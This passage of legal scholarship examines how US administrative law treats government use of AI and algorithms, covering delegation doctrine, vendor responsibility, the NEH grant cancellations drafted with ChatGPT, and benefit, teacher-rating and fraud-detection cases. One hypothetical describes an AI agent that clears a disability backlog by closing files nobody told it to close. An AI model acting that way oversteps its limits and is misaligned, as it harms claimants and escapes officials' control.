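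The instruction might still be an intelligible principle, since courts accept vague ones. But the model then has to interpret it, much as an official interprets a statute, and interpreting a general instruction is what delegates do. An agency that defends its prompt this way comes close to admitting that it has delegated something. The agency would do better to test the model on old files, count the wrongful terminations and payments, and publish the standard it used. That would restore some of the precision that Coglianese and Lehr relied on, though only as a check on the model's answers.

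The loss of the formula also matters for public debate. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, valued objective functions partly because someone has to state the goal and its trade-offs explicitly, so the public can argue about them. An agency can also publish a prompt, and most people would find it easier to read than an equation. But they could not learn from it how the model trades one consideration against another when the prompt doesn't specify.

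The concession about writing regulations is also out of date. The Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Gemini, which can produce the options, the wording and the justification. Officials can still reject the draft, but they no longer have to specify the possible rules before the system starts.

Agents raise a further problem because they can act in ways that nobody specified. Suppose an agency tells one to clear a backlog of disability files, and it closes every file that lacks a medical report because nobody told it to write to the claimant first. Unlike a broken thermometer, which only gives wrong readings, the agent has found its own way to finish the job. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledged in a footnote that algorithms can yield "unexpected, seemingly original outcomes". In 2017 those outcomes were mostly surprising predictions, whereas an agent's may be actions that have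 already affected someone.

The argument from official control has held up best, and the Supreme Court strengthened it in *Consumers' Research* by treating the FCC's formal approval as enough. If an official must approve each termination before payments stop, an agency can plausibly say that the official made the decision using the model's output as advice. If an AI agent sends the termination letters itself and officials review complaints later, the arrangement looks more like the horse-racing authority's penalties, on which the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree.

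### The vendor as the hidden delegate

An AI model earns nothing from Eldridge's case, but people at the company that built it made choices that affect the result. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in 2008 that when agencies automate, they in effect re-delegate their power to computer programmers. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, return to that argument and to one of its main examples, Colorado's benefits system, which applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. Some were unlawful, including income and asset limits that caused breast cancer patients to lose their public health insurance. Programmers had put those limits into the code, more often by mistake or inattention than by design, and no legislator or agency head had chosen them.

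The maker of a general-purpose model has a less direct influence. It does not write disability rules, but it decides how the model handles conflicting instructions, which requests the model refuses, and when a new version replaces the old one. An update could change the outcome of borderline claims even if the agency had not changed its prompt.

In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that the private nondelegation doctrine does not fit government use of a company's AI system, because they see the doctrine as mainly a way to prevent corruption. They reason that an algorithm pursues the objectives its operators set, so it poses no such risk as long as the operators act responsibly and the government actively oversees them. They add that AI might even produce "more accountable and faithful digital agents than human officials".

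Much depends on their condition about oversight. An agency has roughly the authority and surveillance that *Adkins* required if it can inspect the vendor's choices, test each update and refuse it. Many agencies that rent access to a commercial model will have less. The vendor's interests also vary with the task. An AI company probably has no stake in whether Eldridge is disabled, but it has a large stake in a regulation on AI companies that its model drafts. In *Carter Coal*, such a conflict of interest was enough for the Court to strike down the delegation, without proof that the large producers had abused their position.

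In *AI Systems as State Actors*, Crawford and Schultz (2019) propose holding vendors, not the AI systems themselves, responsible for the harm the systems do. The Constitution mostly binds government, but courts treat a private party as a state actor if it performs a traditional and exclusive public function, if the state compels its conduct, or if it acts jointly with the state. Crawford and Schultz's main precedent is *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract was a state actor.

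Crawford and Schultz contrast that doctor with a company that sells the state a hammer. The company is not responsible for what officials build with the hammer, whereas the doctor uses professional judgment to do part of the state's job. They think an AI vendor resembles the doctor when its system takes on part of an official's decision. One of their examples, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses about 100 criteria to score, from 1 to 20, the danger a child may be in. In a lawsuit over Michigan's automated fraud findings, a court had already let claims against software companies proceed on the theory that the companies were state actors, though only at an early stage, when it had to assume the allegations were true.

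The proposal would cover less of today's market than its title suggests. Crawford and Schultz focus on systems designed for government work and say in a footnote that their reasoning would not affect general-purpose AI sold to agencies. An agency that builds a benefits process on an ordinary commercial model may therefore have no vendor in the doctor's position, unless another contractor configured the model for the task. The civil rights statute in the Michigan case applies to people acting under state law, so it also would not ordinarily reach a vendor working for a federal agency.

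This approach does avoid an all-or-nothing choice. A court could hold that a vendor shares responsibility for a wrongful termination without deciding whether the agency was allowed to automate the decision.

### Competence and authority

Calo and Citron think lawyers ask too narrow a question, and that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the legal test for delegation with the reasons for allowing it. They also doubt that an objective function "bears the slightest resemblance" to an instruction from Congress to officials. Congress gives power to agencies because agencies can build expertise, treat cases individually and respond to change. Officials who buy a system they cannot explain or adjust have given up the qualities that justified their power. Calo and Citron consider software worse than contractors in this respect, because a contractor can at least be an expert, give reasons and adapt. They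 suggest that if agencies only pass cases to a machine, Congress could hire the software company itself.

This was a strong criticism of the systems they studied, several of which had produced results that neither officials nor vendors could explain in court. They acknowledged that lawsuits tend to expose the worst systems, and that officials could in principle become experts in the ones they run. Their argument is harder to apply to a language model that can discuss an unusual file, give reasons and follow a revised policy the same day. The claim that software cannot be flexible therefore no longer holds as a general rule. But the reasons a model gives may not match the process that produced its answer, so its results may still be hard to explain.

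The argument could even favor delegating to AI. If agencies deserve power because they are more expert than Congress, a system more expert than the agency seems to deserve it more. Coglianese, writing alone, suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions, though an automated state might be less empathetic.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested the competence arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered whether accuracy, participation, reason-giving or effects on other people could justify a general right to have a human decide, and concluded that none of them could. He argued that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Human decisions are also a weak benchmark. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court accepted a process in which appeals reversed about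 3.3% of disability terminations. Coglianese and Lehr point out that this figure missed people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed.

Other objections do not depend on how well the machine performs. A model has no appointment under the Appointments Clause, and greater accuracy would not give it one. Justice Alito's constitutional objection to private rulemakers and Justice Procaccia's view that only organs of the state may punish do not depend on private actors doing the work badly. The same is true of Harel, Kolt and Perl's comparison of automation with privatisation, insofar as it concerns who may act for the public.

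If an AI system were better than any official at every measurable part of the job, complaints about errors, bias and rigidity would lose their force. So would Sohlberg's current reason for requiring officials to check AI output, which is that the systems still invent things. The objection that nobody gave the system an office would be as strong as before.

The test is harder to apply when a decision has no correct answer. Whether Eldridge can work is partly a matter of fact, so an agency can compare a model's error rate with its staff's. It can't measure errors that way when the question is whether fairness requires it to let someone keep a mistaken payment. A model could match past officials' choices 99% of the time, but that would make it the better decision-maker only if those officials had chosen well. Even people who care only about performance therefore have to settle who has the authority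 to decide what counts as a good result.

Arguments from authority have their own weakness, because an official can often satisfy them with very little effort. If the objection is that a model holds no office, a properly appointed official can approve its recommendations, perhaps without reading them. Arguments from competence require real review, but only while the machine makes mistakes that a reviewer would catch. A lasting rule that a person must actually examine the file needs another basis, such as a requirement of independent judgment in the contracting policy or in a statute.

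### Administrative law as a model for governing AI

Caputo accepts that AI systems may become delegates and asks how to control them. Political scientists use the terms "information asymmetry" and "preference divergence" for the difficulties of supervising expert agencies, and Caputo thinks people who delegate to AI will face both.

An AI company could use the model to decide how to spend its limited budget for red-teaming, the practice of attacking its own systems to find dangers. An AI system might allocate the budget better than staff with fixed ideas about where the risks are. Caputo would let it do so if it explained its choices and a person approved any very large shift. AI companies also need to ration computing power among their users. If access to computing power ever became essential to ordinary life, users might need enforceable rights against a company that cut them off, much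 as benefit claimants have rights against an agency.

Caputo would also borrow public participation from the notice-and-comment process. An AI system making rules would have to take comments from the people affected and respond to them. This could make its decisions better informed. But part of the value of the human process is that people with power have to read the objections, and a model can answer ten thousand comments without any official learning what the public thinks.

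The analogy also fails in other places. Administrative law works partly because Congress can cut an agency's budget, a president can usually dismiss its head, and officials can lose their reputations. These sanctions have no obvious effect on a model, although operators can test a model in ways that nobody can test an official, such as running it on the same case a thousand times with one fact changed.

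Administrative law, as a model for governing AI, is also under strain within government, partly because agencies are themselves struggling to absorb AI. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University project on the future of the administrative state, finds that attacks on administrative institutions and a rapid influx of automated "solutions" have worsened existing threats to agencies' accountability.

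### What each label does to a claim

A court may not have to classify an AI system as either a delegate or a tool. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many government algorithms are part of an agency's internal management, like a manual or a quality-control office, rather than outward-facing rules or harmless computing aids, because they steer what front-line staff do. Haim then asks whether an algorithm binds the staff who decide cases. If they must follow its output, the agency may have made a legislative rule, which generally requires public notice and comment. If they can depart from it, the algorithm may be only guidance, which the agency can change much more easily.

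Haim expects judges and legislators to have only a marginal effect on this, because lawsuits concern individual errors and most of what matters is decided when the whole process is designed. Still, whether a court called an AI system a delegate or a tool would change what someone like Eldridge could argue.

| How the court sees the system | What the claimant can argue | Whether better accuracy helps the agency |
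|---|---|---|
| A tool | The official's decision was arbitrary, unexplained or procedurally unfair | Yes, often a great deal |
| A delegate | The statute gave this decision to someone else | No |
| The work of a private delegate, the vendor | The agency did not keep authority and surveillance over the company | Not much |
| A binding rule | The agency skipped public notice and comment | No, but the agency can reissue the rule properly |

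Eldridge's case could be reserved for a human only if the AI system were classed as a delegate and the statute did not permit the delegation. Classing the system as a delegate also carries a risk for claimants. Once a court accepts that a machine can hold delegated power, Congress can expressly authorise the delegation, and officials may start to blame the machine. Crawford and Schultz describe state governments that already took roughly this position about systems they had bought: "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand."

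If an AI system is a tool, the official who uses it answers for everything it does, including results the official did not expect and cannot explain. A federal court took this approach in 2026 when it treated ChatGPT's output as the government's own in the dispute over cancelled humanities grants. Treating the system as a tool does not prevent an agency from automating Eldridge's case, but the agency would have to defend the termination as if an official had written every word of it.

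## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), together worth over $100 million, received letters cancelling them. The NEH is a federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and philosophy. Each letter ended with the typed signature of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had typed the signature and sent the letters. They had also drawn up the list of grants to cancel, partly by asking ChatGPT about the grants.

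Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders won their lawsuit over the terminations, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, on 7 May 2026. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She also held that they were ultra vires, because DOGE's staff had no power to make them. The use of ChatGPT was important to the constitutional rulings but had little bearing on the ultra vires ruling.

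### From staff ratings to form letters

Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award grants, but the chair must normally wait for a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Peer reviewers and staff assess each application first. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked at the agency for about two decades, testified that chairs accept the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time. He could recall only "a couple" of grants that the agency had ever terminated, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

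In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant made since Joe Biden took office as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with those subjects. The ratings did not themselves end any grants.

On 12 March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government before that year or ever reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day Wolfson sent the two men the staff's spreadsheet.

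Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He submitted the short descriptions from the spreadsheet to ChatGPT, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

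Asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad idea will produce many positive answers. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, explaining only that the industry had influenced municipal officials. It also answered "yes" for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It classed a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature, giving as its reason that the programme "focuses on veterans".

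Fox copied these explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the final list, which marked 1,057 grants as DEI. DOGE cancelled several hundred others without that mark because the Biden administration had awarded them, so a grant could be cancelled even if ChatGPT had answered "no". Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

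McDonald received the list without being told that ChatGPT had supplied the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that some of the listed projects showed no DEI component and should keep their funding, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency. According to one version, the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It did not mention ChatGPT or the rationale recorded for the grant, so a historian who received it could not have learned from it that a chatbot had misread the project.

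### Why ChatGPT was no excuse

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the software. The government could not identify one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

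The equal protection part of McMahon's ruling is the most useful to future challengers. A policy that merely affects racial groups differently is usually lawful unless officials intended to discriminate, but one that expressly sorts people by race must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become its own "for constitutional purposes". Under that reasoning, an agency could not avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that a model did the sorting and has no intentions for a court to examine. In hundreds of cases ChatGPT's stated reason for a "yes" was that the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait, so she treated the government as having drawn those distinctions expressly.

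That step was easier because ChatGPT's output included written reasons. If Fox had used a system that returned only a score, there would have been no written racial classification for him to adopt. A challenger would have had to prove discrimination another way, perhaps by testing the system on descriptions that differed only in the group they mentioned.

McMahon also had plenty of evidence about what the people involved thought. One cancelled grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana. Fox testified that ChatGPT had rightly labelled it DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". McMahon also had his list of search terms and the government's admission that it had ended grants for their perceived relation to DEI. She might well have reached the same result without a rule about AI output, and a later court with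 less evidence could give that rule less weight.

It is unclear whether "adopts" covers systems that act without a person in between. Fox adopted ChatGPT's answers by copying them into his list. If an AI agent had classified the grants and sent the letters itself, no official would have adopted any particular answer. McMahon's point about a chosen instrument should still apply, because officials would have selected the agent and told it what to look for. It would be odd if the government could escape responsibility for discrimination by removing human review that might have caught it.

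None of this makes it unlawful to sort grants with ChatGPT. If the chair had used it to find recipients whose financial reports were missing, McMahon's rule would not have made that use illegal, though ChatGPT's answers, including any mistakes, would still have been the government's own.

### Who ended the grants

The ultra vires claim, in which the plaintiffs sued the officials directly for acting without authority, was harder to bring because the Supreme Court allows such claims only in narrow circumstances. The more usual route, a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, was uncertain because DOGE might not count as an "agency" under the act. Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had also cast doubt on whether ordinary federal trial courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants. McMahon did not decide the Administrative Procedure Act claims, so she did not rule on whether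 using ChatGPT in this way was arbitrary.

She found that Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, and that a presidential order could not give DOGE a power Congress had withheld. In a separate case about access to DOGE's records, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory" and that Congress had not created it. The government's remaining defence was that DOGE had only advised and McDonald had decided.

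McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon concluded that the documents contradicted him so clearly that no trial was needed on the point. Fox had prepared the lists, and he and Cavanaugh had overruled McDonald's objections. On 31 March Fox had told McDonald that DOGE would carry out the terminations that week and would "prefer that you remain on our side". McDonald could not explain why the list of grants to keep included some grants but not similar ones. McMahon called his signature "simply a fig leaf" and thought his only decision had been to let his name appear on the letters.

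McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had usurped the chair's power. She criticised them for relying on a method they did not understand, but she did not rule that an AI system may not decide. The two men would have lacked the power to end a grant even if they had spent a year reading every application and had never opened ChatGPT. If McDonald had typed the question into ChatGPT himself and decided to follow the answers, DOGE's lack of power would not have mattered, although the constitutional violations would have remained.

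McMahon's treatment of AI output makes it difficult to extend the ruling by arguing that Congress gave ChatGPT no power over grants either. If a model's answers are attributed to the officials who adopt them, no power has passed to the model, and the court need only ask whether those officials had the power to act.

The argument is stronger when nobody with authority has adopted the program's answer. Suppose a program ended Eldridge's disability benefit and printed the commissioner's name on the letter. He could cite the NEH case to show that a printed name does not prove who decided. The agency would reply that two other people had demonstrably made the decisions in the NEH case, while here the commissioner's staff had set up the program to carry out the commissioner's policy. McMahon had no reason to consider an arrangement like that.

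### What an official must do before signing

McMahon based the ultra vires ruling on the NEH's statute and on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. She did not cite the older cases on whether an official must consider a decision before signing it.

A 1921 statute let the secretary of agriculture set the fees that agents charged for selling animals at stockyards, but only after a "full hearing". Agents in Kansas City challenged Secretary Henry Wallace's 1933 order setting their fees. They claimed that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear".

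The Court allowed an examiner to take the evidence and assistants to sift and analyse it, as long as Secretary Wallace himself considered and appraised it before deciding. An AI system that summarises a file does roughly what those assistants did. Under *Morgan*, an official could probably use the summary but could not simply sign the result that came with it. The Court left open how much of the underlying evidence the official has to see, which matters if the summary omits a crucial medical report.

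*Morgan* is the closest thing in American case law to a rule against nominal sign-off, but the duty came from a statute that required a hearing, and many decisions, including most grant terminations, have no such requirement. The duty is also very hard to enforce. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the agents had questioned Wallace in court about how closely he had studied the record. The Court said he should never have had to answer, because courts should not examine an official's reasoning this way, just as they would not examine a judge's.

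Since then, courts have generally presumed that officials considered what they signed. A challenger usually needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question them. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court accepted that a trial judge could examine whether the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was the real one.

The humanities plaintiffs got past this obstacle because the government's first account of its decision was incomplete. The government produced 27 documents as the official record, none of which showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had seen more, McMahon found that they were not likely to succeed on the ultra vires claim. In December, citing the census case, she ordered the government to search further, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. She also let the plaintiffs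 question NEH officials and DOGE staff under oath over the government's objections, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. This process produced the emails and testimony that won the claim, and the first evidence that DOGE had used ChatGPT.

Someone in Eldridge's position would have much less chance of getting that far. He would have one file and one letter, and the court would presume that the official had read the file. A computer log might help him more than testimony would. If the log showed that the official had approved four hundred terminations in six seconds each, someone in his position could argue that nobody had considered the evidence, without asking what the official had been thinking.

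### Passing a decision to an outsider

Other cases concern officials who openly hand over a decision. Courts were once wary even of subdelegation within an agency. In *Cudahy Packing Co. v. Holland* (1942), the Supreme Court held that the head of the federal wage and hours office could not let regional directors issue subpoenas. Five years later, in *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrench & Lumber Co.*, it allowed the federal price administrator to do much the same under another statute. Courts now presume that officials may delegate to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise.

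*U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) is the leading case on delegation to outsiders. Federal law required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, but only where competitors would be "impaired" without them. The FCC left some judgments about impairment to state regulators, who knew their local markets. The appeals court in Washington ruled against the FCC because Congress had not authorised this delegation. An agency remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but it is harder to tell whom to blame when an outsider decides. An outsider may also not share the agency's national perspective.

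The court allowed agencies to get facts and advice from outsiders as long as the agencies made the final decision themselves. It added that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" someone else's decision and call it advice, and that a vague claim to final authority would not make an unlawful subdelegation lawful.

McMahon did not rely on this case, and the government's position gave her little reason to. McDonald's email telling Fox "it's your decision" looks very much like an attempt to hand over the chair's power, but the government insisted that McDonald had kept the power and used it. If it had claimed a delegation, a court following *U.S. Telecom* would have had to ask whether DOGE was an outsider. DOGE is part of the executive branch and answers to the president, but its staff were not McDonald's subordinates, and he could not overrule them. The NEH statute also expressly permits one delegation,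 in which the council may let the chair decide on applications for $30,000 or less, subject to the council's later review, but it has no similar provision for anyone outside the agency.

*U.S. Telecom* is less useful for challenging an AI system that an agency runs itself. The court in that case worried that delegating to outsiders would blur responsibility, but McMahon's ruling keeps responsibility for AI output with the government. On that reasoning, the system resembles a subordinate more than an outsider. The *U.S. Telecom* court's remark about rubber-stamping is more promising for a challenger because it concerns how the agency uses advice, whatever its source.

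### Can the signature cases be reconciled?

That remark is hard to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*, where the Supreme Court ruled that a private company's figures were lawful because they had no force until the FCC approved them, even if it did so readily. McMahon's ruling raises the same difficulty, because McDonald allowed his name to go on the letters and the government could argue that this was sufficient approval.

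The FCC could have rejected a figure, and nothing suggests that the company would have used it anyway. McDonald objected to some of the cancellations, and DOGE went ahead with them. An official who approves everything has still approved it, but McDonald's objections had no effect on what went out in his name. Under the NEH's normal practice, chairs followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The council was still not the real decision-maker, because a chair who disagreed could reject its advice.

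The cases also involved different legal questions. In *Consumers' Research* the Court considered whether the Constitution allowed an agency to rely on a private body. McMahon asked whether the officer Congress had chosen made a particular decision. An arrangement could pass the constitutional test and still produce a decision by the wrong person. The rule against rubber-stamping in *U.S. Telecom* may survive for the same reason, because it comes from reading statutes, not from the private nondelegation doctrine.

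McMahon's reasoning is in some tension with the Supreme Court's treatment of the FCC. Like the FCC, McDonald kept his legal power to refuse, since no statute required him to let DOGE act in his name. McMahon looked at whether he had "meaningful decisionmaking authority" in practice, a test that the Supreme Court did not apply to the FCC. An appeals court that considered only formal power could decide that McDonald had given way under pressure, as officials often do, and that the decision was still legally his.

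The table sets out how each approach would probably treat an official who has the power to decide but uses it in different ways.

| What the official does | *Consumers' Research* | McMahon's ruling | *Morgan* (1936), if a statute requires a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the evidence and agrees with the recommendation | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Willingly approves everything without reading it | Apparently valid | Not decided | Invalid, if the challenger can prove it |
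| Objects, but others act in the official's name | Probably no real approval | Ultra vires | Invalid, unless the official considered the evidence and made the decision |

The middle row describes the most likely way for an agency to misuse AI. When an official approves an AI system's four hundred terminations in an afternoon, usually no one has overruled the official, who may be busy or may trust the system because it has been right before. McMahon's ruling would be a close precedent only if the official's objections could have no effect, for example because the software sent the letters whatever the official entered.

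### The remedy and the appeal

McMahon declared that the terminations had no legal effect and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. She did not order it to pay the grants, because claims for money under a federal contract may belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The NEH may still end a grant on lawful, individual grounds. If the ultra vires ruling had stood alone, the chair could have read the same list, agreed with it and cancelled the same grants again. The rulings on free speech and equal protection bar him from cancelling them again for the original reasons. The limits on what anyone in government may decide therefore protected the grant holders more than the requirement that the right person decide.

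The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 6 July 2026. On 5 August McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees, after the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for 15%. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The scholarly associations have their own appeal, filed in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, according to the Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*.

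The government can challenge the ultra vires ruling on several grounds. It can argue that the dispute is about contracts and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, or that McDonald's testimony created a factual dispute that needed a trial. It can also point out that the Supreme Court requires an ultra vires claim to identify a specific statutory prohibition. The NEH provisions that name the chair and the council mostly concern awarding grants, as McMahon acknowledged, and do not expressly forbid anyone else from terminating them. She answered that DOGE had no statutory power to exceed, so the case was more basic than a dispute about how far a power extends.

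The Second Circuit could also uphold the result on free speech grounds alone, without addressing McDonald's signature. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's ruling, so future challengers can cite McMahon's reasoning only as persuasive authority unless the appeals court adopts it.

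## US courts on algorithms in benefits, employment and sentencing

The best-known American lawsuits over government algorithms have mostly been about procedure, whereas the humanities grant holders won partly because the wrong people had made the decision. The people who sued over algorithms had lost care, jobs or money, so they usually had standing, and they could rely on the due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Several courts found serious faults in the software, but they generally told the agency to explain or repair it rather than to have a person take over the decisions.

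### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live outside institutions. Each year an assessor visited the participant, filled in a six-page inventory of needs and typed the answers into a computer form. The state's software then calculated the participant's budget by starting with a fixed sum and adding or subtracting money for each answer. For one woman it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged that some budgets had fallen by as much as 42%, and that the state treated its method as a secret.

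The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes how the state built its budget tool. The state started with records for 3,512 participants but could use only 733, because so many had missing data or identity numbers that matched nothing. One record showed a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little money. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had not done so. Staff used to reconsider the tool's figures, and 62% of budgets rose afterward, but the state had abolished that step.

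Appeals did little to correct the errors. Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase the state had never defined. If the first reviewer refused, they received no reasons. They could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. The hearing officer also had no power to change a budget.

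Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, and that the appeals also violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", allowing challenges to the booklet, and finding someone competent to help each participant appeal. He did not order staff to set the budgets themselves, and he wrote that he was "not requiring perfection". The parties settled that year, and the state agreed to develop a new system. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

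For about 17 years, Arkansas let nurses use their judgment to decide how many hours of home help a disabled person needed. In 2016 it began reassessing people with an algorithm that sorted them into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Some people then went without food or stayed in soiled clothing, according to Midpage (2017), a case-law database. The people who sued said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method, not because nurses had lost their discretion.

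An agency can easily cure a failure to adopt a rule properly. In May 2018 an Arkansas trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm "unless or until" it properly adopted a rule. Three days later officials submitted an emergency rule with the same algorithm to a legislative committee, which approved it. The judge called the state's claim that it was complying "manifestly preposterous" and held the agency in contempt. In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), a majority of the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding, because state law allows emergency rules without public comment and the judge's order had not excluded them. By then the agency had issued a final rule, and the trial court had lifted its ban.

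### Teachers' scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a statistical model licensed from SAS, a private software company. The model compared the test score growth of each teacher's students with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of a low score. Nine teachers and their union sued, as Education Week (2017) reported.

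SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate one person's score after finding a mistake, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score.

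In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let one of the teachers' four claims go forward because they could not check the calculation of the scores that threatened their jobs. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. They won because a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not have them retested. Smith rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores measured teaching too badly to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

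Smith did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if the district could not give teachers due process while using a secret algorithm, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduced a union statement saying that the settlement had in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The duty to explain had much the same effect as a ban, although a vendor that opened its model to inspection could presumably have satisfied it.

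### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let a program called MiDAS decide on its own whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. One of its methods was to spread earnings evenly over a quarter. If someone drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS recorded $100 in earnings for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in January. It then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. MiDAS found fraud if the person didn't answer within ten days or chose certain answers, such as "I needed the money". The person then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

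The complaint in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2019, alleged that Michigan's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 of the program's findings and that 93% of them did not involve fraud. It also alleged that about half of the findings were still wrong after the state brought people back into the process. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case. Gilman, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, puts the number of people accused at over 40,000.

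The Sixth Circuit held that the claimants had a good due process claim if, as they alleged, the state had taken their benefits and tax refunds without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The officials they sued argued that MiDAS had caused any violation. The court replied that "MiDAS did not create itself", and that officials had overseen the program and enforced its findings. Judge McMahon later gave much the same answer about ChatGPT in the humanities case.

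Four years later, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two remaining officials on the ground of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. By then the trial court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had lost money only months or years after the state sent them notices and a chance to appeal. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned such a procedure. It would have reached the same result if staff had carried out every step, because "Technology has nothing to do with it". The dissenting judge thought the injury had occurred as soon as the program found fraud.

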